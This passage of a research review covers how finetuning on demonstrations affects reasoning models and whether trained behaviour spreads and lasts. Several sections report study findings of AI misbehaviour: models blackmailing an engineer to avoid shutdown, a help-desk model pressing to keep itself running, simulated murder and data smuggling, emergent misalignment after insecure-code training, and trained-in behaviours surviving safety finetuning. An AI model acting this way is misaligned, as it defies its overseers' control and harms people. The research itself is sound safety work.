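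The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it is bad at using. Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, and they often format chat answers the same way. A small Llama model rarely uses this formatting in chat, and after training on its answers, Qwen models stopped using it in their mathematics too. A model that learned to reason in its own style through RL has had little practice at solving hard problems in any other.

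The best evidence that the damaged students kept most of their ability is how easily their performance recovered. The researchers finetuned each student on a small number of chat answers it had written before the damage, and this usually restored most of the lost performance. The answers were unrelated to the tests, and a few replies to everyday requests can't teach a model olympiad mathematics.

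Two other tests support the same conclusion. When the researchers started a damaged Qwen model's solution with some text from the undamaged version, its score rose much faster than a Llama model's did with the same help, so the added text did more than give away part of the solution. Some Qwen3 models can answer with their reasoning turned off. Those trained with it off and tested with it on lost less ability, presumably because the training was not applied to the reasoning itself.

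The students did not always recover completely. With 64 attempts per problem, a damaged 30-billion-parameter Qwen model still solved fewer olympiad problems than the original, though the gap was smaller than with one attempt. RL restored performance in some students, but not reliably. Most experiments trained only a small set of added parameters. When the researchers updated every parameter instead, the Qwen students still recovered after training on their own text, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not fully recover. The Llama model also did worse under both labels, so a change of style may not fully explain its lower performance.

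"Style" here covers formatting, the order of steps, and how often a model checks its work. Most people would call checking work a skill, and losing it matters much more than no longer using headings. The experiments don't show which of these changes did the damage.

### A similar author or a stronger one

De la Fuente and Conmy varied which model worded the demonstrations while keeping their content roughly fixed. GPT-4.1 wrote answers that showed concern for animal welfare or, in a second experiment, argued for the model's own continued operation. Different models then rewrote these answers to make the reasoning more explicit, and the researchers finetuned a small student model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each version.

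The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA's science questions after training on its own rewrites than after training on GPT-4.1's. Training on rewrites by Sonnet 5, a stronger teacher, also lowered its accuracy. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's family, preserved accuracy about as well as the student's own. So similarity to the student's own writing seems to have mattered more than the author's capability.

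However, GPT-4.1's rewrites instilled both behaviours more strongly than the student's did, so a developer changing a model's behaviour may have to choose between a stronger effect and less damage.

Researchers trained Qwen3-32B on reasoning and answers written by Claude Opus to make it less prone to harmful, self-interested acts. Training on Claude's text alone lowered the model's GPQA accuracy. When the researchers also included Qwen3-32B's own answers to unrelated requests from the start of training, the model recovered most of that accuracy and still committed few harmful acts in simulated scenarios. Accuracy did not recover when Claude Sonnet answered the same unrelated requests instead, so the benefit came from Qwen3-32B's own writing rather than from more varied prompts.

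The timing of the student's answers also mattered. Adding them after the main training, rather than during it, restored accuracy but weakened the new behaviour. The researchers also warn that the mixture may preserve good reasoning on generic questions while leaving it damaged on prompts like those in the Claude data, which they did not test. The experiment with two labels suggests this could easily happen, since that student kept its ability in one context and lost it in another.

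### Keeping the teacher's ideas and the student's style

Developers of reasoning models want to pass on a stronger model's ideas without its style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by having a teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, and a student model, Qwen3-8B, write each demonstration together. Qwen3-8B's developer had already trained it to reason.

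In a method called TESSY, the student and the teacher take turns writing. The student begins, typically with a phrase like "Okay, let's see", and writes up to 20 tokens. A small classifier finds the point where connecting phrases give way to problem solving, and deletes everything after it. The teacher continues from there until a second classifier detects that the teacher has started writing connecting phrases, and then the student takes over again. Once the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer. The teacher supplies up to 78% of the tokens.

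The researchers compared TESSY with other ways of writing demonstrations for the same pool of programming problems.

| Demonstrations for Qwen3-8B (scores in %) | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, the released model | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 69.2 |
| Teacher writes everything | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 | 66.5 |
| Student reasons, teacher writes the final answer | 35.3 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 64.5 |
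| Student writes everything after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 62.3 |
| Best of five attempts by the student, as judged by the teacher | 54.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 | 66.8 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 70.1 |

The first three tests measure programming. Finetuning on the teacher's text lowered the student's score on LiveCodeBench-Pro by 3.25 points, while using TESSY raised it by about 11.3. On OJBench, finetuning on the teacher's text cut the student's score by more than half, even though the teacher itself scored 44.6%, according to Huang and colleagues.

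The table also shows that demonstrations can fail even when the student writes them. The student's reasoning made a poor demonstration when it had already seen the teacher's answer, perhaps because it could skip the work of finding the answer. Training on the best of the student's own attempts did little harm but added almost nothing. TESSY seems to have worked because its demonstrations contained new ideas in a form the student could use.

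A difference in reasoning length may explain part of the result. The tests limited reasoning to 40,000 tokens, and a student that learned to reason at the teacher's length might have reached that limit more often. When the researchers compared the two sources of demonstrations on OJBench, GPT-OSS-120B needed a limit of 64,000 tokens to do slightly better than TESSY did with 40,000. Huang and colleagues suggest that the student's tendency to reason more briefly may have led the teacher to finish sooner, but they don't measure how much of the student's improvement came from the shorter reasoning.

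Similarity mattered even within the Qwen family. Qwen3-8B scored 1.9 points lower on OJBench when trained on demonstrations that a larger Qwen3 model had helped write than when trained on ones it had helped write itself. TESSY's advantage over training on the teacher's own text was only 1.1 points when the teacher was also a Qwen model, compared with about 17 when the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B.

The larger student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained roughly one or two points from finetuning on the teacher's text, and considerably more from TESSY. This single comparison suggests that stronger students may be harmed less by demonstrations from another author.

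Connecting words may also affect the reasoning as well as the tone. TESSY leaves words such as "wait" and "but" to the student, and these are often where a writer decides to check a step or try something else. In the experiments on model size in the previous section, the largest model's advantage was mostly in predicting such words. TESSY may therefore help partly because it lets the student choose when to change course.

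### How the loss treats unlikely words

The standard loss may make these problems worse for strong models, because the tokens to which the model gives a low probability have the most influence on training. Li and colleagues' alternative loss nearly ignores such tokens. They also tried a simpler fix, which kept the standard loss but skipped every token to which the model gave a probability below 20%. With this fix, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 22.7% when it trained on every token.

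In a smaller model from the same series, the least likely tenth of tokens accounted for much of the standard loss's poor result. Training on only the most likely tenth worked better than training on all tokens. This surprising result fits the idea that good demonstrations mainly show a strong model which of its abilities to use.

Li and colleagues' comparisons across model sizes are the most relevant to whether SFT keeps working. In mathematics, the alternative loss had a larger advantage with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than with a 3-billion-parameter one. On general requests, the standard loss was better for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the alternative was better for the one with 14 billion. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that the alternative reduces errors faster than the standard loss at the start of training if the model's predictions are already good, and more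 slowly if they are close to random guesses.

A developer can't ignore unlikely tokens altogether. On the puzzles made of text characters, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after training with the standard loss and none with the alternative loss. If a demonstrator is weaker than the model overall but occasionally has an idea the model lacks, the model will assign low probability to both that idea and the demonstrator's mistakes, so the loss can't be used to distinguish them.

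Improbable text is not harmful in itself either, as the lists of numbers showed. The lists probably did no harm because they gave the students no new way of reasoning to copy. If so, the loss would do the most harm when the unlikely tokens are part of someone else's reasoning.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation avoids most of these problems by never asking the student to copy a finished text. The student writes a response, and a teacher model then reads it and works out how probable it would have found each token. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, describe the most common version, which gives the token *y* at position *t* a score of

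$$\Delta_t = \log q_t(y_t) - \log p_t(y_t)$$

where *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is about −1.6, and training makes it less likely. The updated student then writes new responses, and the process repeats.

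These scores estimate how far apart the two models' predictions are. There are two standard ways to measure this distance, both called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sums run over every possible next token *v*. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher might write. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalises a student for writing tokens the teacher wouldn't. On average, the per-token score above equals the negative reverse KL.

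Suppose a teacher starts a proof with induction 50% of the time, with contradiction 49% of the time, and with an irrelevant remark 1% of the time. One student gives the three openings almost equal probability, and another nearly always chooses induction.

| | Induction | Contradiction | Irrelevant remark | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Student that spreads | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
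| Student that commits | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that covers both good openings, even though that student makes an irrelevant remark a third of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the one that uses only one good opening. SFT minimises forward KL on text from the demonstrator, whereas on-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL on text from the student. Reverse KL is attractive for a capable student because the student can keep its own way of doing things, provided the teacher also gives it a reasonably high probability.

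A stronger model is also not necessarily a better teacher. Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student that initially averaged 25.5% on six sets of competition mathematics problems. The student didn't improve with a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained by the same recipe, even on practice problems that the teacher had solved. It reached 31.6% with a teacher of its own size, made by giving the student more RL. That gain came from practice problems that both teachers had failed, so the student wasn't learning correct answers. Yang and colleagues argue that it learned where to stay undecided between several ways forward. This is encouraging for a developer with no stronger model to copy, although the same-size teacher first had to learn its skill through RL.

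The method also has a weakness when the student goes wrong early. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the teacher judges each token given everything the student has already written, including its mistakes. The teacher may signal that a step was bad, but it never shows a complete correction. Sun and colleagues therefore have the teacher write one whole step from each point the student reached, and train the student on those steps. Unlike in DAgger, the teacher never takes over during the attempt.

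Sun and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks carried out through text commands. On tasks in unfamiliar settings, a 3-billion-parameter student succeeded 25.4% of the time after SFT, 60.5% after ordinary on-policy distillation, and 82.1% after training on the teacher's steps. Its 7-billion-parameter teacher succeeded 76.9% of the time. The comparison scores came from another group's experiments, so small differences mean little, but the gap between SFT and the other methods is large. Training on the teacher's steps requires only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a model whose developers don't release its probabilities. But the student must again copy another author's words within each step, and this experiment used a student and teacher from the same family.

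### Whether the student's own text prevents forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) is among the papers that argue that on-policy learning, in which a model trains on text it generated itself, reduces this forgetting. If so, a capable model should learn from its own text whenever possible. But most of the evidence compares RL with SFT, which also differ in what they reward and how often they give feedback.

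Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated these factors. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They varied whether the student or the teacher generated the text, whether the loss was forward or reverse KL, and whether the learning rate was 0.00001 or 0.00005. Every combination had the same number of updates.

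It made almost no difference who wrote the text. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Accuracy with forward KL stayed between 71% and 73% in every combination, while with reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%, depending largely on the learning rate.

Forgetting also depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of who wrote the text. With forward KL, the students learned the new task about equally well at either rate, so the higher rate had no clear benefit. When Piskorz and colleagues tried more learning rates on the arithmetic task, students forgot slightly less with the teacher's text in nearly every comparison.

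Students trained on their own text did better on harder versions of the arithmetic task under both kinds of KL, but this advantage did not reliably last through a later round of RL. In another experiment, the teacher was instructed to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly continued in English. The others nearly always switched to Spanish, including those trained on their own text with forward KL, so using their own text was not enough to preserve the students' style.

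### Why the results might differ

These findings seem to contradict those on off-model text, but the settings were very different. Piskorz and colleagues' students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, their teachers came from the same families, and their reasoning ran to at most 2,000 tokens. In the TESSY experiments, Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively in long reasoning, and its main teacher came from another company. None of these studies tests both explanations on the same models, so any attempt to reconcile the findings is inference.

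Plausibly, the learning rate determines how much finetuning changes a model, and who wrote the training text determines how harmful that change is. A student loses little of its own style by imitating a teacher from the same family, and a small student may not have developed a way of reasoning worth preserving. If this explanation is right, the choice of author should matter more as models get better at reasoning in their own way, unless larger models also get better at absorbing other authors' styles. There is a hint of this in Qwen3-30B-A3B's results.

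The teacher's plain text might have done less damage under gentler training. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, the same as Piskorz and colleagues' higher rate, but trained for up to nine passes, or about 5,600 updates instead of 150. However, TESSY raised the student's programming scores with the same settings, so the learning rate can't explain the different results. Researchers could train Qwen3-8B on GPT-OSS-120B's text at several learning rates to see whether any of them teaches the new skill without the damage.

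### When nobody can write out the reasoning

Most of these methods assume that models reason in ordinary language, but future models may not. Long RL training could turn a chain of thought into shorthand that people can't read, or a model could pass its internal activations between steps without writing words. A person could then still demonstrate a good answer, but not the reasoning that should lead to it. The blog post *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?* rates six ways a developer might respond.

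| Option | Main difficulty | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Train on reasoning in ordinary language anyway | May not carry over to how the model really reasons, or may cost ability | Acceptable |
| Train on answers with the reasoning left empty | The model will reason when in use, so training and use differ greatly | Poor |
| Keep the model's own reasoning and attach an outside answer | The answer doesn't follow from the reasoning | Acceptable |
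| Keep the model's own reasoning and slightly improve its answer | Someone must be able to improve the answer | Acceptable, and fairly promising |
| Translate written reasoning into the model's internal form | Translation would probably lose too much | Poor |
| Use RL instead of SFT | Depends on having suitable tasks | Acceptable |

None of the six gets the post's top rating. A commenter is more hopeful about translation, arguing that a long enough text could capture most of what a model's activations contain. The post's author doubts that human words exist for everything a model computes.

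Researchers have since tested training a model on outside answers attached to its own reasoning. They had GPT-OSS-20B reason about programming problems, attached programs written by the small model GPT-4.1 nano, and trained GPT-OSS-20B on those programs. The programs often didn't match the reasoning. In one case, the reasoning described factoring each number using a table of primes, but the program calculated a common divisor without factoring anything.

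After this training, GPT-OSS-20B did worse on olympiad mathematics. It did not get meaningfully worse when the researchers removed the examples in which the program contradicted the reasoning. The damage was greater when the model reasoned at greater length, since an answer from another author can contradict a more detailed plan in more places. Training on chat answers in pirate style did not cause this damage, because the reasoning behind them was short and the answers barely depended on it.

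The TESSY experiments offer some further support. When the student, Qwen3-8B, wrote the reasoning and the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the final answer, the student's score on LiveCodeBench v5 fell by almost 20 points, more than when the teacher wrote everything. Huang and colleagues don't establish why. The teacher could read the reasoning before it answered, so contradiction between the reasoning and the answer is only one possible cause.

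Filtering out contradictions worked for GPT-OSS-20B because the researchers could see what it had planned. If nobody could read a model's reasoning, a developer would have no direct way to find the examples that damage the model. Small edits to the model's own answers should cause fewer contradictions, but an edit that changes the method could still conflict with a plan the editor can't see.

Another commenter on the post points out that a developer can choose which of a model's own attempts to train on by checking only their answers, as in rejection sampling. Each answer then comes from the reasoning that precedes it, which avoids the mismatch with an outside author. However, the model still can't learn answers it never reaches.

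## Whether behaviour learned from demonstrations spreads and lasts

Developers can't demonstrate good conduct for every situation a model will meet, and they often keep training the model after SFT. So a behaviour has to carry over to situations the examples didn't cover and survive later training. Small changes to the examples can make a behaviour spread much further, but demonstrations can also teach a model things nobody intended.

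### Stating the reason for a behaviour

De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to box its answers to mathematics problems, but it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to non-mathematical questions. They then repeated the training with a sentence added to the start of every response, stating that the model always puts its final answer in a box, and the model boxed 94.5% of its answers to those questions.

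The model may simply learn to write the sentence and then tend to act accordingly. The habit spread just as well (97.4%) when the researchers left the boxed answer out of the loss, so that training never directly pushed the model to write a box.

But the sentence's meaning was only part of the cause. When the researchers replaced it with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model still boxed 62.5% of its non-mathematical answers. With other irrelevant sentences the rate was at least 21.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. A developer who adds reasons to demonstrations and sees a behaviour spread should check how far it spreads when an irrelevant sentence replaces the reasons.

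They also tested the effect of giving reasons for more complex behaviour, using the animal welfare and self-preservation data from the previous section. One version of each answer spelled out the reasons for the behaviour, while another gave similar advice for ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on the first version showed the behaviour more strongly in new situations. In one test, a model acting as a university help desk kept recommending that the university leave it running during an account migration, although the user had asked only for a short note about an incident. The concern for animals did not spread to unrelated coding questions, which the animal welfare model still answered normally.

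### Anthropic's larger version

These experiments imitate a much larger study by Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* aimed to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional scenarios, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three scenarios.

The researchers first finetuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude resisted similar temptations, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses under an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and act openly, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the bad option, and training on them worked much better.

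The most efficient dataset was quite unlike the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so Claude faced no temptation itself and took no action beyond replying.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
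| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

One step in preparing the advice mattered far more than the others. Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, the rate was 19%. The rewriting could change both the advice and the reasons given for it, so the result shows that the quality of demonstrations matters a great deal, but not how much of the improvement came from the reasons.

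Training on situations that resemble the tests can also make a model look better than it is. This training lowered misbehaviour scores on the tests but did not improve the results of Anthropic's broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

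Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, Claude falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about AI systems that misbehave. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but in the tests Claude acted on its own with tools. *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, adds that a scaled-down version of Anthropic's alignment training only slightly lowered the rate of misbehaviour in a smaller model, and that the rate stopped falling early. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, more demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped much.

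The researchers therefore also tried to change the model's default behaviour. Before any chat demonstrations, they trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Model-Spec Midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues published in 2026, follows the same order. They trained Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents and then on the Claude Opus responses mentioned in the previous section, which reflected a philosophy of impermanence. They also released a version trained only on the responses. De la Fuente and Conmy tested both versions in simulated scenarios where the model could commit murder or smuggle data out of a system. The average rate of these acts was more than 40% for the original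 model, 12.3% for the version trained only on the responses, and 4.3% for the version trained on the documents first.

The improvement was uneven, however. Smuggling fell from 20% to zero, while murder rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. The rise could be chance, since there were about 300 trials of each kind, but it is a reason not to rely on the average alone. The documents also seem to have reduced the harm to the model's abilities. Accuracy on GPQA was 56.6% with them and 46.0% without them, compared with about 70% for the original model.

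### When the wrong behaviour spreads

Narrow demonstrations can also change a model much more broadly than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful answers, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment.

The best-known figure for GPT-4o, 20%, probably overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions Betley and colleagues had picked because the questions drew out interesting behaviour. The rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

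Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, so that comparing the two would cancel out any general damage from finetuning. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

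The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, where misalignment was 13.4 percentage points higher after training on insecure code. For the open models, the table gives the difference in points on a ten-point scale for two training runs.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
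| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

The effect was stronger in larger models. Its correlation with model size was 0.67, and 0.90 when the researchers trained models on medical data instead. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study in which bad medical advice produced misalignment rates of about 42% in Qwen3-32B and at most 9% in an 8-billion-parameter model.

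This is a direct comparison of model sizes, but the trend depends heavily on the few models with around 200 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o's size is an estimate. DeepSeek's base model is as large as its chat model, yet it showed a significant effect in only one of two runs. Another study, of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, found the opposite trend, but it was not statistically significant. Size is also only a rough measure of capability. Stronger models may plausibly draw broader lessons from narrow examples, which would help explain the spread of both good and bad behaviour, but the evidence isn't strong enough to establish this.

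Models that were better aligned before finetuning also deteriorated more, even after accounting for size. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that such models may just be more sensitive to finetuning in general.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) questions how researchers measure the effect. The measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions asked, the model that judges the answers and the score that counts as misaligned, and it may not distinguish bad intentions from lost ability. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behaviour separately in eight open models and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change, which is good evidence that the problem comes from the content of the demonstrations rather than from finetuning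 itself.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can avoid most emergent misalignment by stopping training earlier. They saved each model at intervals during training and looked for the last version that was not significantly less aligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment, these versions had learned an average of 93% of the intended skill. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of it by step 8 of 40, before its alignment deteriorated.

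Stopping early requires knowing what kind of misbehaviour to test for, and a test that finds no significant difference may have missed a small one. On prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, the early version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The two results may be compatible, because a model can become good at a task before its loss stops falling.

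### Traits that come from the demonstrator

A student can also pick up its demonstrator's faults from examples that don't obviously show them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind finetuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 general prompts, with responses from different models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the student picked up its habits of doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Responses from other companies' models to the same prompts did not have this effect.

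Deleting the examples that seemed responsible for a behaviour barely helped. Without the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date, the student was still almost as confused about the year, but replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with another model's removed the confusion. Similarly, deleting 540 prompts that involved role-play barely reduced blackmail, while replacing Gemini's responses to them eliminated it.

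The cause is unclear. The remaining Gemini responses may contain milder versions of the habits, or the student may learn to imitate the kind of assistant that would write such responses, including habits they don't show. Either way, a developer with an imperfect demonstrator can't rely on filtering to keep its faults out of the student, and may need to replace the faulty demonstrations with better ones. The same effect should make it easier to pass a good trait, perhaps developed through RL, from one model to the next.

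### What later training erases

A behaviour that spreads as intended may still not last. As the first section described, de la Fuente and Conmy trained one version of Qwen3-32B only on Claude's responses, and it lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour when they later finetuned it on harmless data. Another version, trained on documents before the responses, lost at most 39% under the same conditions. The behaviour also lasted longer when they mixed Qwen3-32B's own answers to unrelated requests into the alignment training from the start.

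The method of later training also affected how much of the behaviour survived. The researchers had taught the behaviour by adjusting a small set of added parameters. Further training of those same parameters erased more of it than training a fresh set or updating the whole model. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, so they are worth following up but don't reliably rank the methods.

The harmless data may have been unusually good at erasing the behaviour. Qwen3-32B had written the answers itself, so training on them probably moved it back towards how it behaved before it was trained on Claude's responses. Harmless data from another source might erase less of the behaviour, but as the previous section showed, training on another author's text can reduce a model's abilities.

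De la Fuente and Conmy did not test whether the behaviour would survive RL, which is what most developers do next. Kutasov and colleagues did, using four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution. They ran RL on tasks meant to make the model harmless, and the versions that began with better behaviour still behaved better throughout. This is encouraging, but the RL encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the demonstrations. RL on programming tasks that reward shortcuts would be a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

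Better evidence on ordinary RL comes from two large commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares versions given only SFT after pretraining with the released models, which also went through RL and other training. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, and on 50,000 prompts from real users.

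Most of Gemini's measured safety behaviour seems to come from pretraining and SFT, and later training neither erased it nor added much. The researchers had not expected this result and warn that it may not apply to other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. The result also doesn't show that a developer could skip RL, because a model trained with RL may have written the demonstrations.

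### Larger models and longer pretraining

Most of these results on lasting behaviour provide little evidence about what happens as models grow. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models, and they say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. De la Fuente and Conmy used models of different sizes for different experiments, so their results can't show a trend with model size either.

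Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. In larger models, the desired behaviour declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards. They found the same pattern in TinyLlama, a small open model, as its pretraining grew from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

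Their explanation is that a model holds on most firmly to the data it has seen most of. Under some simplifying assumptions, they derive how much a small amount of further training worsens the model's fit to its alignment data and to its pretraining data:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{alignment}}}{\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}} \sim \frac{|D_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|D_{\text{alignment}}|}$$

where Δ is the change in fit and |*D*| is the size of the dataset. With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and 30 million of alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 100,000 times as much. The derivation treats the model as learning all the data together, whereas real training goes through the datasets in order, so the ratio is at best a rough guide.

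The size comparison could also be explained more simply: larger models may learn more from each demonstration, so they would learn the opposite behaviour faster too, without any special pull back towards pretraining. Ji and colleagues have separate evidence for such a pull. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour ended up worse after training on the opposite, which faster learning alone wouldn't predict. But they showed this in models with only 2 and 7 billion parameters.

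*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It proposes that the examples that do most to undo alignment are those whose responses differ most from what the aligned model would have written. The standard SFT loss also gives these examples the most influence. A developer could therefore look for risky examples before training, even in a dataset that seems harmless.

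Some behaviours learned in finetuning fade faster in larger models, but not all do. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that some behaviours they had deliberately trained into models survived safety finetuning, and did so more often in larger models. A developer therefore can't predict from model size alone whether a particular behaviour will last.

Longer pretraining may also make a model's abilities easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) finetuned versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining. Before finetuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After finetuning to follow instructions, it was up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its performance had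 dropped to that of a version pretrained on half as many tokens.

To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise damaged the models more the longer they had been pretrained, and so did finetuning at a fixed learning rate. Pretraining kept improving the base models, but past a certain point the growing damage from finetuning outweighed the improvement.

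This experiment tested the effect of longer pretraining, not of larger models. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens, but it had seen far fewer tokens per parameter and might decline later. The experiment's results are also hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' theory that pretraining leaves patterns finetuning can barely shift, because Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made those patterns easier to disrupt. However, the two groups measured different things, and neither tested models near the size of current commercial ones.

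Springer and colleagues found that a lower learning rate can limit or delay the damage. But it can also make the model learn less from the demonstrations, so a developer may have to accept either some loss of ability or a weaker version of the behaviour.
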